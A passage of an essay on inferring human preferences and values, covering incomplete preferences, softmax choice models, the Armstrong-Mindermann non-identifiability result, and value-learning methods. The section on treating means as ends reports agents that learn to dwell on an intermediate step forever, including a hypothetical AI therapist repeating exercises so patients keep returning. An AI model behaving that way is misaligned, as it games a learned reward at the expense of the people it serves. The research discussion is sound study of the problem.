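well-being = (1 − α) × bottom of the range + α × top of the range,

where α is between 0 and 1. Nothing in the person's preferences determines α.

Suppose the widow's range runs from €1,500 to €2,600 a month, and her neighbour's life is worth exactly €1,800. The widow counts as worse off with α = 0, but better off with α = 0.5, which values her life at €2,050. The choice also changed who counted as poorest in the Dutch data, where only 42% of the people in the poorest tenth when ranked by the bottom of their range were still there when ranked by the top. The cautious choice, α = 0, tended to give priority to people who found the comparison hard. Two thirds of those ranked worst off under it had answered "Don't know", and they had higher incomes than the rest.

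### Telling incompleteness from indifference

A person who has to choose will pick something even if she has no preference, so an ordinary choice does not show whether she had one. One remedy is to let people delay. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* describes an experiment in which people could choose between a sure gain and a lottery immediately, or postpone the choice until a second session. To check for indifference, the experimenters added a small gain for choosing immediately. Someone who gives up money to wait is not indifferent between choosing now and later, but she may be waiting because she expects to be surer of her preference by then.

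Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked students in Maastricht to choose between two urns 21 times. Drawing a ball of the student's chosen colour won €15. In the first urn, the chance of winning fell from 100% to 0% in steps of five percentage points. The second urn always held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Students could also let a random device choose between the urns. If a student attached a single value to the unknown urn, at most one of the 21 known chances could match it, so she should use the device at most once.

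Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 48% used the device at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl left out 20 others who had made plainly inferior choices, but the results were similar with them included. In a second experiment, a guaranteed €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% used the device at most once. Trouble distinguishing options of nearly equal value is therefore an unlikely explanation for the first result, since it should have affected both experiments.

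Some people may also enjoy leaving things to chance, or use it to spread their risk. To test for this, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added a task to *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* that measured what participants would pay to randomise. Someone who likes randomising should pay for it, while someone who merely can't rank the urns has no reason to. Of the participants who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they wanted to randomise. The rest fitted both explanations. Since about half of all participants had shown the pattern, roughly a quarter of all participants gave clear evidence of incompleteness.

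In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 participants to each compare 50 pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, participants could answer that the first gamble ranked higher, that the second did, that the two ranked exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would estimate their preferences from the first three kinds of answer, ignoring any pair they could not rank, and use the estimate to pick a gamble for them.

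Of the participants, 39% said at least once that they did not know, but this was the answer in only about 3% of comparisons. Several results suggest that people did not use this answer to mean a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. People also tended to say they did not know when two gambles differed a lot, and to call them equal when they were more alike. In a separate test that hid some of the payments or made them hard to calculate, 76% said at least once that they did not know.

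When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants exact probabilities, 37% still failed to rank at least one pair, so uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of the incompleteness. They conclude that most of it came from tastes, in this case people's uncertainty about how much risk they wanted to take. Being unsure how much risk to take resembles the widow's problem of comparing meaning with comfort more than the unknown urn does.

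However, someone who answers that they don't know how they rank two gambles might still have a complete ranking that they haven't worked out. The 39% estimate for the share of people with incomplete preferences may also be too low, because people may have gaps they are unaware of. In another part of the experiment, which some participants did first, participants had to pick one gamble from each pair. Their picks contradicted 14% of the strict preferences they reported when all four answers were available. These reversals were most common on the pairs that other participants could not rank. Counting every reversal as a sign of incompleteness raises the share of people with incomplete preferences to 98%, but careless answers and changes of mind also cause reversals.

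Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, studied consumer goods instead of gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti report that participants chose between headsets, and that 35% of those who could pay a small cost to defer a choice did so. Transitive but incomplete preferences described most of these people better than a utility function did. But indifference is also common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick as many gift-card bundles as they liked from each of 50 menus. A complete ranking fitted the choices of 100 of them fairly well, and 83 of those 100 were indifferent between at least two bundles.

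In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's method because participants could not teach the algorithm that they would rather randomise. In their own experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could randomise between the shapes instead of choosing one. They also stated the known chance of winning that they considered as good as each bet, as a single number or a range. People randomised in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases, and a taste for spreading risk another 38%. The remaining 30% fitted neither explanation, and were inconsistent with any complete preferences that met some weak further conditions.

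Their comparison of squares and rectangles is especially relevant to meaning and comfort. The two squares differed in area by about as much as the two rectangles, and people picked the larger shape about equally often (58% and 55% of the time). But squares differ only in side length, while one rectangle can be longer and narrower than another. People treated the squares as an even bet in 50% of rounds and the rectangles in only 18%. They gave a range for at least one bet in 32% of rounds with the squares and 54% with the rectangles. Weighing one dimension against another seems to produce gaps, while a simpler comparison produces ties. However, one of the rectangles is in fact larger, and there may be no fact about which of the widow's weekends is better.

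In Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures*, participants who had the option not to say how they would mix two lotteries used it only about 10% to 15% of the time. All these estimates depend on the method, and nobody has measured how often people fail to rank a painful, meaningful experience against a pleasant, empty one. More data may not settle whether incomplete preferences fit a given person. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that checking this is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

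### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' three-stage model allows such gaps. When the daughter chose between the letters and the cinema, the second stage, commensuration, combined her separate judgements by giving loyalty a weight of 0.4. The widow has no such weight for meaning, so her second stage produces only a partial ranking, which places the hotel with dinner above the hotel without it and leaves the cottage unranked.

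Her third stage then requires a rule for acting on an incomplete ranking, such as keeping to the status quo or tossing a coin. A single utility function combines the last two stages, because the utilities already determine the choice. Separating them lets us distinguish a widow who goes to the cottage because she prefers it from one who goes because she has to go somewhere.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two ways to commensurate values without weights, which are putting one value absolutely first and setting a limit on one value while maximising another. If the widow puts meaning first, she goes to the cottage. If she requires a comfort score of at least 2 and then maximises meaning, the cottage is ruled out and she goes to the hotel, with the dinner as a tiebreaker. She might also change methods with the situation, applying the comfort limit when she is ill and putting meaning first when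 she is well. She does not have to repeat all three stages every year, since she may go to the cottage out of habit, relying on a comparison she made long ago.

A modeller can keep the values separate by giving each weekend a list of scores, such as 9 for meaning and 1 for comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving each option a range of utilities, but this loses information. Under the two utility functions in the table, the hotel ranges from 3.1 to 5.9 and the hotel with dinner from 3.4 to 6.6. These ranges overlap, so someone who saw only the ranges could not tell that the widow prefers the hotel with dinner.

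Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to use models that allow for values that cannot be compared, so that the systems can point out a hard choice instead of hiding it behind a single score. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An assistant with one utility function would recommend one of the two, even if she had never decided how much freedom was worth to her.

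The proposed framework does not specify how people weigh different values against each other. A modeller who could choose a new method for every decision could fit any behaviour, as with Maurice's menu labels. Testing the framework therefore requires fixing the widow's method in advance. If she uses weights between 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the free dinner should leave her undecided, but she should choose the cottage once its comfort score rises above about 5.6.

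## Estimating the function from choices and reports

A widow may have a utility function that nobody knows, including her. An analyst can estimate it from what she chooses, what she says she wants, or both. But people don't always make the same choice when given the same options. Suppose she looks through photographs of her husband on 16 of 20 evenings and watches television on the other four. If her utilities stayed the same and she always picked the option with the higher utility, she would make the same choice every evening.

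### Choices with some randomness

Analysts therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The standard formula is the *softmax* rule, which Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, use to model how people work out each other's motives. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = e^(u(A)/τ) / (e^(u(A)/τ) + e^(u(B)/τ)),

where τ, the *temperature*, sets how random the choices are. At a very high temperature she might as well toss a coin, and near zero she almost always takes the better option.

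Under this rule, the odds of choosing A over B are e^((u(A) − u(B))/τ). The widow's odds of choosing the photographs over television are 16 to 4, or 4 to 1. If τ is 1, the best estimate of the difference in utility is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Suppose that on other evenings she can either phone her sister or watch television, and that she phones 60% of the time. Her odds of phoning are then 1.5 to 1, which gives a difference of about 0.41. The utility of the photographs is therefore about 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 higher than that of the phone call, so she should choose them over the call on about 73% of evenings. If she chooses them on only 30%, this function is wrong.

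Her choices do not reveal the temperature, because a utility difference of 1.39 at a temperature of 1 predicts the same behaviour as a difference of 13.9 at a temperature of 10. The same choices could therefore come from wanting the photographs slightly more and choosing carefully, or from wanting them far more and choosing carelessly.

### One funeral and three motives

A man drives four hours to his aunt's funeral. He may have loved her, or think that a nephew ought to go, or fear what his relatives would say if he stayed home. Suppose that each motive alone would make the utility of going 2 higher than that of staying. With a temperature of 1, he then goes with probability 0.88 whichever motive he has. An observer who thought the three motives equally likely before seeing him go should still think so afterwards.

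The motives lead to different predictions elsewhere. These probabilities are invented:

| Motive | Aunt's funeral | Visiting her grave alone | Funeral of an uncle he disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Duty | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Fear of gossip | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If the observer learns that he visited the grave alone, she can update by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability of each motive by the probability of the visit given that motive, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Love rises from one third to 0.69, duty falls to 0.21 and fear of gossip to 0.09. To separate duty from fear of gossip, she would need to know how he treats an obligation nobody else has heard of, such as a private promise to his aunt.

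He may also have all three motives to some degree. Participants in Stanley and colleagues' experiment seem to have thought of motives this way. One player chose between two pairs of payoffs for himself and another player, who sometimes predicted the choice. A model in which predictors placed the chooser on continuous scales, such as self-interest and altruism, matched the predictions better than over 15,000 models that sorted choosers into types.

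The choices people are given affect the estimate as much as the formula does. When someone divides a fixed sum with a person who has less, giving more also narrows the gap between them, so generosity looks the same as a dislike of inequality. Stanley and colleagues separated the two motives by drawing each payoff at random from 1 to 5. They compared 526 possible utility functions and found that most people put some value on a stranger's payoff but valued their own about nine times as much.

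They also warn that a function without a separate term for altruism will attribute generosity to a dislike of inequality. Similarly, a model of the nephew with terms for duty and gossip but not love would attribute his visit to the grave to duty. It might fit his past choices well and still mispredict his next one. The experiment deliberately left out self-image, social norms and how an outcome came about, which are probably most of what a funeral means to a nephew.

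### Wanting something and choosing well

These methods assume that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. If π is what she would do in every situation, then

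p(R) = π.

They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: for any R, let p be a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Even a complete record of what the widow would do in every possible situation therefore leaves open what she wants. If she refuses the grief pill every time, at least three accounts fit:

- She wants to grieve, and she chooses what she wants.
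- She wants relief, and she always chooses what she wants least.
- She wants nothing in particular, and refuses out of habit.

This problem is worse than the usual ambiguities. The arbitrary zero and unit of the scale are harmless, and an analyst can resolve other ambiguities by watching how someone who always chooses well acts in enough different environments. More watching doesn't help here, because all three accounts predict the same behavior from her in every situation.

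The second account sounds absurd, and one might hope to reject it for being needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that reverses any reward function before applying p. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Adding two minus signs to a program that describes a widow who wants to grieve makes it describe a widow who wants relief. This barely lengthens the program, so simplicity gives no reason to favour either account.

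They also argue that the simplest accounts, such as one in which a widow wants nothing, are likely to be false. A realistic account has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that records such details for one person would be long. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. The argument about minus signs requires only a language that can express them briefly.

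The usual reply is to add assumptions about how people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann mention researchers who estimate someone's preferences together with particular limitations, such as short-sighted planning or a tendency to overvalue what is immediately available. Analysts who make different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour, as with the woman who plans to avoid an epidural and then asks for one in labour. If an analyst assumes that she chooses what she wants apart from random slips, her request is strong evidence that relief matters more to her than she thought. If he assumes that people overvalue immediate relief, her plan is better evidence of what she wants.

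Another reply treats apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and attention. A widow who accepts the first funeral director she phones may care about the price but not have the energy to compare ten quotes. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could explain many biases in theory but would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for. They are more hopeful about a method that starts from a planner like the softmax rule and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

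Each of these replies adds something that behaviour cannot supply, so none of them refutes the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*, and point out that people must already share some, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. We can therefore have good reason to believe that the widow wants to grieve, but that reason rests partly on what we assume about people in general.

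Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour, because their answers are behaviour too. A planner, the process that turns preferences into behaviour, could make them say the opposite of what they want. The assumption that people usually mean what they say is modest, but people can be unsure whether their own choices are rational. When two psychologists argued with participants about choices like those in Allais's example, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational.

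### What people would choose and what would make them happier

Even if people mean what they say, their answers depend on the question. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. In one scenario, they compared a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 and left time for six.

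On average, people's choices matched their predictions of happiness 83% of the time. When students compared a job that paid more with one that allowed more sleep, 23% of those who expected a difference in happiness thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money. Only 1% had the opposite mismatch. When the options were an apple and an orange, 5% gave mismatched answers, in no particular direction.

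People in these surveys gave up happiness more often for money than for something more meaningful. One scenario asked them to choose between an easier, better-paid life and a career that would require more sacrifices but bring fame and influence after death. In Denver, 14% expected to be happier with the legacy but chose the easier life, and only 2% did the opposite.

The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life, so Benjamin and colleagues could estimate how much each aspect contributed to their choices. These are some of the weights, where 0.12 means that an extra point for purpose on a seven-point scale went with an extra 0.12 points on a six-point scale of choice:

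| Aspect | Weight |
|---|---|
| Own happiness | 0.46 |
| Sense of purpose | 0.12 |
| Control over one's life | 0.08 |
| Family's happiness | 0.08 |
| Social status | 0.06 |

By these estimates, it takes nearly four points of purpose to make up for one point of happiness. Happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and all 12 aspects together accounted for 41%. Purpose counted for more relative to happiness in some important decisions. When students chose between following an interest and following a practical career, purpose had a weight of 0.17 and happiness 0.27.

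The table probably understates how much purpose matters. If a student expects meaningful work to make her happy, some of the effect of purpose on her choice is counted as an effect of happiness. Benjamin and colleagues also think unmeasured aspects probably inflated the weight on happiness.

They considered whether the mismatches were just failures of self-control. In 28% of cases, what people said they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose, as with the daughter who wishes she preferred her father's letters to the cinema. Using the second answer instead of the first did not change the main results. Only 7% of the students, when asked about any mismatches in their answers, called them mistakes.

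People gave meaning much more weight in a second survey. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), about 4,600 Americans chose between options that differed on a few aspects of well-being, drawn from a list of 136. The researchers randomly selected which aspects differed and by how much. Meaning and morality were among the aspects that respondents weighted at least as heavily as happiness.

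The difference in method may explain much of this. The students had to guess how purposeful and how happy each option would make them, and the two guesses could overlap. In the second survey, people were told how the options differed, so they could consider more meaning at the same level of happiness. But Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that such abstract questions may also lead people to describe the preferences they wish they had.

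Both surveys asked about hypothetical choices. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, reports a survey of 561 American medical students who had just ranked hospital training posts in the national scheme that assigns the posts. The students reported their rankings and predicted how happy and satisfied each post would make them. Their rankings and predictions implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige, so the gap between choice and expected well-being also appears when the choices are real. Predicted ratings of life as a whole came closer to the students' choices than predicted ratings of how happy they would feel.

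None of this research tested whether people want a painful experience because of what it means. Its weights are also averages, and no single weight on pain could describe the widow, who wants pain only when she is mourning.

### Valued for the sake of something else

Even an accurate list of utilities can leave out why someone wants the things on it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want flu. A utility function can assign high values to being vaccinated and to being free of flu without showing that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid flu.

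He proposes calculating the value of an outcome *o* from its own value and its effects:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is how much she values *o* for its own sake. Its impact through another outcome *x* is

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o)),

or how much she cares about *x*, multiplied by how much *o* changes its probability. In the full version, these are the probabilities if someone *brought about* *o*, so an outcome gains nothing from merely being good news.

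Suppose two women each value a birth without an epidural at 3 (the numbers are invented). The first wants to be alert when she meets her baby, which is worth 10 to her. She believes she has a 0.9 chance of this without an epidural and a 0.6 chance with one, so the impact is 10 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 3. The second values giving birth without an epidural for its own sake, so r(o) is 3. If a doctor convinces both that an epidural would not make them any less alert, the first woman's value falls to 0 and the second's stays at 3. As with the daughter and her father's note, no one could have predicted this from the starting values alone.

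Knowing what people want things for also helps to predict preferences they have never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy.

His objection applies to a flat list of utilities. An analyst who knows how much Miriam values her health and what she believes about vaccines can calculate what a vaccination is worth to her, and de Font-Reaulx agrees that Jeffrey's theory can represent this. Meaning is harder to fit into de Font-Reaulx's own formula, which counts only causes and effects. The widow sees grieving as a way of loving her husband, not as a means of bringing that love about. The formula would therefore have to include the whole value of her grief in r(o), as it would for someone who valued grief for no further reason.

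Confusing means with ends can do serious harm when a machine acts on the result. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this with a three-state example. An agent starts in an ordinary state, where each step is worth 0. Its attempts to leave usually fail, but eventually it reaches an intermediate state, where each step is worth −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward, and then it returns to the ordinary state.

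Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the ordinary state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. That is 0.97 per step, the best possible average.

Suppose the estimated reward function gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the agent get there. By this estimate, a full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

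People often prefer a step because of what it leads to, but common methods of learning from human choices tend to assign the value to the step itself. In one experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. After learning its rewards from human feedback, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist that learned to value these exercises in themselves might repeat the one-minute version forever, because a cured patient would stop coming. Likewise, an AI grief counsellor might learn that people value crying, which sometimes helps them accept a death, and keep a widow crying long after it had stopped helping. The theorem covers only the three-state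 example, but both cases share the features that cause the problem there, an intermediate step that is easy to repeat and a goal that is hard to repeat.

### Learning reasons as well as rankings

Some recent systems ask people to explain their judgements. In the system described in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model shows a person examples of an agent's behaviour and asks what she thinks of them. It then suggests which features she seems to be relying on and others she might consider. After she replies, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

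They tested it on 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent that picked apples in a small grid, parts of which belonged to other agents, was behaving respectfully. The system's answers matched their later judgements 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue (both figures are adjusted so that guessing would score 50%). In the second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an emergency, and the figures were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

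Participants had quite different ideas of respect. Some cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others used as many as seven features, and only one pair of participants used the same set. The dialogue was most useful in this study, where with four examples per person it did better than small neural networks trained on 30. In the driving study, where people agreed more, neural networks trained on 30 examples did better than the dialogue, reaching 79%. The dialogue system ran on GPT-3.5, so a current model might do better.

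Several participants changed their definition of respect during the conversation, some of them because of the system's suggestions. This may be an advantage if they had never thought about what respect meant. But if such a system suggested to a widow that she was refusing the grief pill out of guilt, and she agreed, it would be hard to tell whether guilt had already been her reason or had become her reason through the suggestion. Blair and colleagues tested whether the system predicted people's judgements after the conversation, and that test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

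*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to learn agents' reasons from demonstrations and comparisons, without a conversation. The method starts with a list of named values. For each value, it learns a separate reward function that defines what the value amounts to in a given setting. It also learns how much weight each agent gives to each value. An agent's overall reward is the weighted sum of these reward functions.

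They evaluated the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the road network, correlations between values made the weights harder to learn. For example, if the fastest route is usually also the safest, a driver who takes it could care about speed or safety, just as the nephew could be at the funeral out of love or duty. The method also assumes that a weighted sum of values can represent a person's preferences. It therefore couldn't represent those of the widow whose view of pain depends on whether her husband is alive, unless one of the values already took that into account.

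Other researchers, including Tan Zhi-Xuan, have called for *thick models of value*, which would represent people's choices along with the reasons and social norms behind them. A thick model of the nephew might record that he went to the funeral out of loyalty to his aunt, along with what he thinks loyalty requires.

The tests of reflective dialogue and learned value systems involved apple orchards, road emergencies, firefighters and traffic, but not experiences that people want for their meaning. Childbirth would be a good place to start. A system could ask women late in pregnancy why they did or did not want an epidural, then predict which of them would accept equally strong pain relief without an injection. Their answers to that offer would show whether knowing their reasons had improved the predictions.
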